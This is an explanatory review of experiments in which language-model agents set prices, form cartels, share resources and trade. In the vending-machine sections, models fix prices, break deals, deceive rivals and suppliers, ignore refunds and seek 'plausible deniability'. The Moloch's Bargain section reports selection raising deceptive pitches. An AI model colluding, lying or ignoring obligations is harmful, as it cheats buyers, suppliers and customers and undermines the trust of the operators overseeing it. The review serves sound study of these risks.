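The percentages for two sellers are measured against the correct competitive price of 1.47. Two patient sellers, with a stated discount factor of 0.95, settled at 1.80, 22% above that price. Two sellers told to count only the current round's profit settled at 1.47. With one seller of each kind, the price was 1.62, 10% above the competitive level.

Unequal access to data had a similar effect. When only one seller could see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58, 7% above the competitive level. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without the data stayed at 1.60 while the better-informed one tested lower prices and settled at 1.55. This fits the theory of self-enforcing high prices, in which undercutting is more attractive when the rival may not notice. In the lamp market, a shop needs a discount factor of at least 0.57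 to keep charging the monopoly price if its rival would notice every undercut, and at least 0.73 if its rival would notice only half.

A difference in model size had almost no effect on the price. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one settled at 1.78, though they took 458 rounds on average instead of 195.

Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning program already trained against another Q-learning program. None of the 20 runs settled. The lower of the two prices in round 1,000 averaged 1.51 (2% above the competitive price) when the program had stopped learning and 1.58 (8% above) when it had not. These percentages aren't fully comparable with the 22% for two language models, which is based on an average price.

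Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to the inability of Q-learning programs to interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate. But an unfamiliar partner alone may be enough to cause it. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues also lost most of their coordination when they met Q-learning programs from other sessions, and 1,000 rounds may be too few to rebuild it.

Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini as a check, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers settled at 2.31, far above the monopoly price. The price fell to 2.00 when a patient seller was paired with a short-sighted one, and to 2.09 when the sellers had unequal data. Prices had also fallen with DeepSeek, but with GPT-5-mini they stayed above the monopoly price. The drop to 2.00 would even have raised the sellers' profits. The profit gain index is 0.96 if both charge 2.00, but only 0.14 if both charge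 2.31, because so many buyers leave at the higher price.

### More sellers

The published percentages need correcting for markets with more than two sellers, because Keppo and colleagues measured every price increase against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Each extra rival makes it costlier to charge more than the others, so the competitive price falls as sellers join. *Who Leads and Who Collects* gives 1.33 for four sellers with the same demand settings, and the same formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

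| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Published increase | Corrected increase | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

In the published figures, the increase over the competitive price is half as large with four sellers as with two. With the correct competitive price, the increase is the same for both. Buyers do pay less when there are four sellers, but mainly because the competitive price is lower.

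The last column better supports the idea that extra sellers make coordination harder. The monopoly price rises with the number of sellers, so four sellers have more to gain than two, but they capture a smaller share of that gain. Four sellers also took 542 rounds to settle, and five never did. The figure for five sellers is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so it understates what most of them charged.

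Three sellers are the exception, since they reached the monopoly price exactly and almost as quickly as two sellers did. Prices of 2.00 might reflect a preference for round numbers as much as skill at coordinating. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports a more regular pattern in repeated auctions, where language-model bidders coordinated in small groups and competed as more bidders joined.

### Different models in the same market

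A market where sellers use models from different companies is a more realistic test than one where they use two sizes of the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tests such a market with four sellers and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All were the cheapest versions on offer in September 2026, with reasoning set as low as possible. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The index uses the four-seller competitive price of 1.33 and monopoly price of 2.05.

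| Models in the market | Profit gain index | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
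| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low index can reflect overpricing rather than competition. Four GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because their prices drifted so high that many buyers stopped buying. Buyers in that market were worse off than under a monopoly. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs got stuck at a price of 3.00, where each seller made less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

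Mixing models had no consistent effect. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual combinations varied more, but none differed significantly from its single-model markets in the main statistical test after correction for the number of comparisons. The strongest evidence of a real effect comes from the market with one seller of each model. Its index was 0.38 lower than the average of the four single-model markets and almost equally low in both batches of runs, and the difference was significant in a second test even after correction. Buyers in that market did nearly as well as under competition.

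The models' opening prices explain much of the pattern. In every run, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models barely changed them, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to end up at higher prices. GPT-5 nano never stopped adjusting its prices. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

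The sellers that kept the price up earned less than their rivals. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek's profit index was 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they split their two instructions between rival sellers. The seller with the first instruction charged more but earned less.

### What the software shows the model

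*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a shop can use the same model to set prices. In the first, which follows Fish and colleagues, the model reads the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets one price per round. In the second, the model reads only a summary of its own results. Every 25 rounds it assigns probabilities to a list of possible prices, and the software draws from them until the next update. A shop might choose the second version because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

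Two sellers with the full record kept prices high even in a test market with identical goods, where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Two sellers with summaries soon ended up near the lowest prices available in that market.

Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, in a market with similar but not identical products. Prices stayed high when the model wrote odds instead of a single price. They fell most when the model couldn't see its rival's prices and when it got a summary instead of the full record. Each variation had only five runs, and results differed widely from run to run, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

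The models' notes changed in the same way. When the models had full records and could see rival prices, they discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes. When they had summaries and could not see rival prices, they did so in 3–6% and wrote mostly about which prices had earned a profit. A regulator who examined only the model and its instruction would miss this difference.

The second arrangement can still appeal to a firm whose rivals use conventional learning programs, despite its low prices. Against each of four such programs, a seller with summaries earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by charging less while the slower program was still experimenting.

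The full-record arrangement did less well against a learning program that calculated from its rival's prices what every other price would have earned. The program priced just below the language model and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the model stopped charging its high price and both prices fell. High prices came easily against a very simple opponent that raised its price one step after any round with a sale and lowered it one step after any round without one. The language model matched this opponent's price from round 3, and both were at the highest allowed price by round 21. That was a single run, but it shows that pairing the model with a different kind of algorithm doesn't necessarily bring prices down.

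### Where the studies disagree

The most consistent finding is that language-model sellers charge higher prices when they can track their rivals' past prices than when they can't. This held with different models and in experiments by two research groups. Coordination also seems harder with more than three sellers, although the published percentages overstate the effect.

Two studies found different effects of patience on prices, perhaps because their instructions differed greatly in strength. Fish and colleagues changed their second instruction to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Keppo and colleagues removed the price increase entirely by changing the stated discount factor, but they told their short-sighted sellers to ignore the future altogether.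 A mild preference for early profit should not matter much even to a perfectly rational seller, since a discount factor of about 0.40 is enough in theory to sustain the monopoly price in this market. No one has tested whether language models respond sensibly to intermediate discount factors.

The studies disagree more sharply about price wars. Fish and colleagues found that warnings about them raised GPT-4's prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, however, found that DeepSeek wrote about price wars far more often than the other models, in 53% of its notes, yet its own markets had some of the lowest prices. Claude mentioned them in 4% of its notes and kept prices high. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. Their high prices seem to depend less on the threat of retaliation than on their starting prices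 and how soon they stop adjusting them. Concern about price wars may well have contributed to GPT-4's high prices, but it doesn't explain high prices across models.

Results for mixed markets differ partly because the mixtures differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in the Cournot setting of Lin and colleagues, and mixed pairs coordinated about as much as identical ones. This agrees with the overall average in *Who Leads and Who Collects* but goes against the broader claim by Keppo and colleagues that coordination is fragile when sellers differ. Their claim holds up better for differences in goals and data than for differences in the model itself. Even the ranking of models may not last. GPT-5 nano never settled, GPT-5-mini settled above the monopoly price, and GPT-5.2 averaged somewhat below it, although all three come from the same company.

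## What happens when the sellers can message one another

Most of the sellers in these experiments could see each other's prices but could not message one another. An agent that runs a whole business usually needs an email account to deal with suppliers, and it can use the same account to write to its rivals.

### What a message can change

Suppose both lamp shops charge 15 and would prefer to charge 20. Without messages, one has to raise its price first. A shop that moves to 20 while its rival stays at 15 sells no lamps that round, and its rival's profit rises from 75 to 125. With messages, shop A can propose that both move to 20 in the same round, so neither has to take that loss. They can also use messages to agree on which of the sustainable prices to aim for.

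Messages also let sellers divide a market. One shop could sell only desk lamps and the other only floor lamps, or they could take turns winning the best customers. A division of products is easier to enforce than a price floor, because a shop can see at once whether its rival stocks floor lamps but might miss a price cut of one cent.

Messages don't change the profit each shop makes at a given pair of prices, so each can still gain by undercutting the other. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and bind nobody. An agreed price lasts only if the shops value future profits enough to sustain it even without messages.

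A seller can still profit from making a promise it intends to break. If A persuades B to charge 20 and then charges 17, A earns 133 instead of the 75 that each earns when both charge the competitive price of 15. B, having believed the message, earns only 40. If B then returns to the competitive price for good, after two more rounds A will have earned less in total than if it had kept its word. But an agent that expects the deal to collapse soon has a reason to break it first.

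### Price floors by the third round

In a simple test described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price. They all had the same wholesale cost, and each was trying to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10, warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

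Anthropic then removed all direct channels. The agents could still see each other's listed prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but that is harder to judge, because competition also brings sellers with equal costs and the same goods to a common price, just above cost. Matching is evidence of coordination only if the common price is well above 10, and Anthropic gives no price levels for either version.

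Price matching can help keep prices up, since a seller gains little from a price cut that its rivals copy immediately. The private channel changed how openly the agents coordinated, but it isn't clear how much more buyers paid because of it.

Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to the agents' similarity, since agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. It expects agents with more varied backgrounds to behave less alike. Similar agents don't always cooperate, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could exchange messages, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time.

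### Chat in an auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* covers a wider range of models, in eight-round auction games with three buyers and three sellers. Sellers set asking prices and buyers set bids without seeing the other current offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their ask and bid.

The prompt told every agent to maximise its total profit. It described the agent as purely an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks. It also explained how to send messages, compared the messaging system to WhatsApp and allowed agents to stay silent, but it did not suggest any topics.

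Models from every major developer used the chat to coordinate. Sellers proposed minimum asking prices, assigned each other slightly different asks and took turns making the most profitable trades. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers that they had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83 and suggested holding their asks at 85.

To measure this, the experimenters had another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and assign an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Models that reason at length before answering often had higher shares, with 71% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 compared with 26% for its V3 model. One exception was Grok 3 Mini, which reached only 30% on a high reasoning setting.

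The score depends on what agents wrote, so a seller could receive a 10 for proposing a price floor that nobody respected. These percentages therefore don't show the share of games with a working cartel. The judge, o3, was also one of the models under test, with a share of 51%. Its findings are sometimes inconsistent. In examples listed under the same game number, it credited both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with starting the sellers' scheme.

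The score also combines cartels with deals between a buyer and a seller. High scores still appeared in runs where agents could message only the other side of the market. Claude Opus 4 received a 9 for repeatedly arranging to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, which gave them a trade at 52. Such a pair can use a high bid and a low ask to make sure they are matched, which defeats the purpose of sealed bidding. But most trade involves a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price. DeepSeek R1 proposed one of these deals to undercut the other sellers, which is what a cartel tries to prevent.

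The results are therefore better evidence of how readily each model tries to arrange trades by message than of how much it raises prices. They are quite strong evidence of the first, because the prompt contained no instruction to coordinate.

### Vending machines at the same location

Eight rounds are also too few to show whether an agreement lasts. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs a much longer simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices, handles refund requests and pays a fee of $2 a day. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

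Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several models each run a machine at the same location, and they can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A one-cent price cut can therefore take most of a rival's sales, which gives each model a strong incentive to break a price floor.

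In a round from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 faced Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 organised a "price cartel" with them. Bottled water went up to $3, and Futurism quoted the model's reaction, "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also raised its rivals' costs by sending them to expensive suppliers while it cooperated with them on prices.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, colluded less often than earlier Claude models but still took part in both price fixing and market division. After accepting one proposal, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It often threatened a price war if another machine dropped below the agreed price. It warned one rival that it and its partner had far deeper reserves and that the rival would run out of money first. These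 threats are much closer to the textbook trigger strategy than anything in the Q-learning experiments, because the model stated the punishment in advance. Despite these deals, it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five games played in June by Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model to start any price collusion, and it came last. Opus 4.8 agreed to collude when invited, but GPT-5.5 never did. A price floor kept by only two of three sellers gives them little protection when customers choose the cheapest machine, since the third can price just below it.

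Andon Labs also ran the two Claude models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. The share of its emails about coordination was more than double the share for Opus 4.8, so the number of emails isn't the whole explanation.

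### The $2.15 floor

The July round shows in the most detail how these agreements break down. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran machines side by side on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. They knew that their competitors were AI models, but they couldn't tell which model was which because each had a human pseudonym.

Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes an early deal among all three models, which were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

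*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, describes what happened next. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it to management, because it considered the move competitive, not fraudulent. It then matched the price of $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

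Sol had given up one cent of a 65-cent margin. If the machines would otherwise have shared the customers equally, selling to all of them at $2.14 would almost triple Sol's profit on water until the others reacted. Buyers gained very little. Sol and Opus 5 were both below the agreed floor but still charging 43% more than the bottles cost. A broken agreement doesn't by itself restore competition, though further undercutting could bring the price down.

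Opus 5 next suggested that each machine sell different products, so that neither would have to trust the other on price. Sol wanted price floors for similar products instead. Opus 5 refused, recognising that this would break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Later it wrote to Sol again, offering to end the penny war and accept a fixed price after all. In its private reasoning, however, it planned to offer cooperation while undercutting Sol on the most profitable goods. Sol turned the offer down and reported it.

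Kimi K3 was less careful. It made a deal with Opus 5, but Sol declined to join and undercut them both. Opus 5 then broke its promise to Kimi by immediately lowering its own prices, and waited a week to tell Kimi.

All three models eventually joined agreements, and each broke at least one. Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also reports. These counts don't show how often each model broke its deals, because a model that makes more deals has more to break, and Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Still, with 14 agreements broken in six games, an email accepting a price floor is poor evidence of a stable cartel. Finding out whether a cartel exists requires looking at the prices the sellers charge afterwards and how long they keep them.

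### Whether collusion paid

GPT-5.6 Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Several reports instead highlighted a record balance of $11,182 for Opus 5, which TechRepublic wrongly attributed to the competitive runs. That figure is Opus 5's average in the single-agent version, where it has no rivals to collude with or betray.

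In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with newer models, and none of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. However, it invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers, and the other two models also lied to suppliers.

The single-agent scores help to compare the two rounds, because they show roughly what each model earns without competition.

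| Model | Arena round | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

The results give no sign that the cartels worked well for their members. The two July models lost at least as much to competition as the September ones, when they should have lost less if their agreements had protected profits. The three September sellers earned about $26,600 in total, compared with $17,600 for the three in July. This doesn't prove that collusion was unprofitable, because the models differed and there were only a few games. The model that proposed the most deals didn't win in June or in July.

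### Profit, penalties and the simulation

The instruction to maximise profit gives a model a reason to consider a cartel, but models differ a great deal in how they act on it. All of these experiments gave agents that goal and little else, yet GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation in June, and Opus 5.5 rejected collusion throughout September in the same kind of game.

The same goal gives each model a reason to cheat, though theory suggests that patient sellers should resist. Three sellers of identical goods need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain the monopoly price. The Arena score counts a dollar earned on the first day the same as one earned on the last, so the models had no reason to be impatient for most of the year. The threat of retaliation becomes a weaker deterrent only near the end.

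A better explanation may be that the models were trying to beat each other. Andon Labs says only that scoring is individual, but TechRepublic reports that the mission was to make more money than the other models. In the lamp market, two shops that charge the same price are level, whether that price is 20 or 15, so a shop that cares only about its lead gains nothing from a cartel and loses nothing in a price war. But if it cuts its price to 17 while the other shop stays at 20, it gets 93 ahead in a single round. Ordinary firms care mainly about their own profit, so they might keep agreements that contestants would break. The Arena's results could therefore make real cartels between agents look more fragile than they would be.

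The sellers faced almost no penalties. In the July round, models could report each other to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and the management never intervened, despite repeated complaints from GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead.

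There are signs that the prospect of a penalty would change some decisions. Opus 4.8 declined one proposal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Before accepting another, it checked whether anyone might report it and concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that refused to collude on ethical grounds. A model that refuses for ethical reasons should still refuse in a market without enforcement, but one that refuses only to avoid punishment may not. Penalties could also make collusion harder to detect. Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

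As that remark shows, the models often knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told TechCrunch that this might have affected their behaviour, but he doesn't find the results less worrying because of it. In his view, nobody minds when people do terrible things in video games because we trust them to know what is real, but it is less obvious that AI models can tell the difference.

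This is a good reason for caution about using such agents in real businesses, but it doesn't show how the simulation affects the rate of collusion. A model may collude more than it would in an actual shop if it treats the customers paying the higher price as fictional, or less if it treats the scenario as a possible test of its conduct. This doubt applies equally to Opus 5.5's thirty refusals and Opus 5's cartels.

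## Why common practice can favour quick gains

Keeping prices high takes some restraint, because each seller gives up sales it could win today by undercutting. Other profitable practices take no restraint, such as ignoring refund requests, which Claude Opus 5 did in the vending-machine games because it saw no clear penalty. A real shop that did the same would keep the money this week but might lose some of those customers for good.

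Several things can lead profit-seeking agents to share a practice that favours quick gains. Operators may judge their agents over too short a period, or copy whichever agent earned the most. The harm may fall on someone else. Agents built alike may also all make the same choice.

### Short scoring horizons

Suppose a practice earns an agent 10 now and costs it 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, the practice is worth

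10 − δ ÷ (1 − δ)

At a discount factor of 0.8, the later costs amount to 4 in today's terms, so the practice is worth 6. At 0.95 they amount to 19, and the practice is worth minus 9. The break-even point is about 0.91. An impatient agent that adopts the practice isn't making a mistake, given how it values the future.

A firm is more likely to give its agent a review date than a discount factor, but the effect is similar. Suppose each use of a practice earns 10 immediately and costs 1 in every later round. If the operator adds up profits after 10 rounds, a single use shows a gain of 1. Using the practice in every round looks far better, with a net profit of 10 in the first round, 9 in the second and 8 in the third, for a total of 55 by round 10. The running total doesn't fall back to zero until round 21. By then the firm has built up costs of 21 a round, which continue even if the agent stops.

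The vending-machine models faced a hard cut-off of this kind. Their score was their bank balance at the end of the year, so any costs after the last day did not lower it.

### Costs that fall on others

Now suppose five agents share a market and split the later cost equally, so each use of the practice costs every agent 0.2 a round. The table shows what one use is worth to the agent that chooses it.

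| Who bears the later cost of 1 per round | Discount factor 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 6 | −9 | −89 |
| Five agents equally, including this one | 9.2 | 6.2 | −9.8 |
| Outsiders only | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At 0.95, an agent that would refuse the practice if it bore the whole cost now gains 6.2 from it, whatever the other four do. If all five adopt it, each has a net loss of 9. This is the problem of the commons, and overfishing is the usual example.

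*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned that example into GovSim, a test for language models. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the population collapses. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons.

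Most models of that time did badly. GPT-4o, the best of 15, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku never got past the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose goal was to maximise its own profit regardless of the others, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33%. They attributed most of the failures to weak reasoning about the long-term effects of greedy choices, which suggests that better models should do better.

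Some newer models have preserved the shared pool in a similar game, though only under favourable conditions. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a pool worth $120 that doubles each round in the same way. When the agents were equals, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 preserved the pool in all five runs. The temptation was weak, however, because taking $3 gained an agent only 0.25 points after accounting for its share of what remained. Borah then made one agent a "king" that moved last and could take everything left. With GPT-5, the pool never survived and lasted fewer than four rounds on average, while with the older GPT-4o it still survived every time. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a fixed scoring period encourages.

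Thinking about the other agents doesn't necessarily help agents preserve a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5 that couldn't communicate. With a standard prompt, the resource lasted 27% of the year on average. A prompt that told each agent to predict the others and respond to the prediction raised this only to 32%, because an agent that expects the others to fish has a reason to fish first. A third prompt had each agent work out from the situation that the resource was contested and take only the share that went with its role. The resource then lasted 85% of the year, and the total catch was almost double that with the prediction prompt. The model and the game were the same throughout, so the agents' incentives didn't make the collapse unavoidable.

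### Copying the top earner

If operators keep whatever sells, agents can adopt harmful practices without reasoning their way to them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products, and twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitch and discarded the loser. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same for election messages and social media posts.

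The models had instructions to stay truthful, and another model checked their messages for false or harmful claims. The table shows results for sales pitches and for disinformation in social media posts.

| Task and model | Training | Wins against the untrained model | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winners only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
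| Sales, Qwen | Winners only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winners and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Social media, Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one version of the training, Llama's sales gain of 6.3 percentage points came with a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. In another, a gain of 5.9 points came with a 14.0% rise. The headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines the larger figure from each. Both rises in deception are relative to a low starting rate, so even the 14.0% rise means about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

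Deception or other harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. But Qwen's sales results don't fit the idea of trading honesty for performance very well, because its pitches became more misleading and hardly sold better. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Selection often seems to push models toward deception, but by very different amounts. The gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

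This experiment selected among the pitches of a single model. In a market, the same selection would happen between firms, and how fast it happened would depend on how they copy each other. Suppose 2% of shops use a misleading pitch that earns 5% more. If pitches spread each month in proportion to what they earn, half of the shops will use it after about 80 months. If every shop copies the top earner, they could all be using it the next month.

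Copying can also remove patient agents from the market. By round 10 of the earlier example, an agent that refuses the practice is 55 behind a rival that repeats it. An operator who compares the two at that point will replace the patient agent, and the remaining agents will behave impatiently even if nobody wanted them to. Strategies that exploit a gap in a rule can spread the same way.

### Agents that all make the same choice

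A bad decision by one agent in a hundred is usually a small problem, but similar agents tend to make the same bad decision at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

The consequences were worse when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues on such a system. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second, which helps an agent only while the others don't do the same. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

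Similarly, the agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma had all settled on the same strategy, so they all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a more varied group, some might have kept cooperating.

Yuan and colleagues consider two agents that must pick different targets from a list of eight without communicating. If both choose with the same probabilities, they pick different targets at most seven times in eight, however those probabilities are set. Their chance of clearing all eight targets in four steps without a collision is at most 27%. In the experiments, identical agents with no randomness in their answers never finished. They kept choosing the same target, noticing the collision and switching to the same new target.

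Similar agents can also take too little. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence that a resource could now support more use, but still left some of it idle. Shared information kept their choices aligned, so a warning about congestion didn't solve the problem of crowding either. Giving each agent something different, such as a private random number, did help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied a related problem, in which agents decided whether to try for a limited resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they had, and found that more intelligent agents can do worse as a group.

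Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but adds that this depends on their motives. That condition is important for sellers, because the competing sellers in Anthropic's work used their private channel to agree on price floors. A forum that helps agents avoid flooding a queue could also help sellers form a cartel.

### Speculators that trade too cautiously

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents already place orders in financial markets, some of them with real money. But most of what economists know about how trading agents affect one another comes from models and simulations, and much of it concerns programs simpler than language-model agents.

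Traders with private information face a problem much like that of the lamp shops. Suppose two speculators learn that an asset is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If each buys the amount that maximises its profit in that round, given the other's purchase, both buy 3.33 units and earn 11.1. If each buys only 2.5, both earn 12.5. Either could then earn 14.1 by buying 3.75, so something has to sustain this restraint. The restraint also leaves everyone else worse off, because the price rises by only 5 instead of 6.7 and so reveals less of what the speculators know.

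Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning speculators can reach such restraint in two ways. The way they reach it depends largely on noise, meaning orders from traders who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

When there is little noise, the programs learn to use the price as a trigger. A speculator can't see its rivals' orders, but it can see the price, and a price far from the expected level suggests that someone has traded too aggressively. The programs respond by trading aggressively themselves, which lowers everyone's profit. This resembles a trigger strategy between sellers. Dou and colleagues proved that it can't work for fully rational traders when prices already follow the asset's value closely, or when noise is so high that the price reveals too little about what rivals did.

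When there is a lot of noise, the programs still earn more than competition would allow, but now because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose an aggressive order earns 12 on average, with results that swing between 40 and minus 16, while a cautious order reliably earns 10. With a learning rate of 0.15, one bad result lowers the program's estimate for the aggressive order from 12 to 7.8. The program then switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the aggressive one again, so it doesn't correct the estimate. The effect of a lucky result doesn't last, because the program keeps using the aggressive order and its estimate comes back down. Aggressive strategies therefore tend to disappear. If every speculator has this bias, they all trade cautiously and profit as a result.

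In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". He reports that collusion appeared at low and high levels of noise but not in between.

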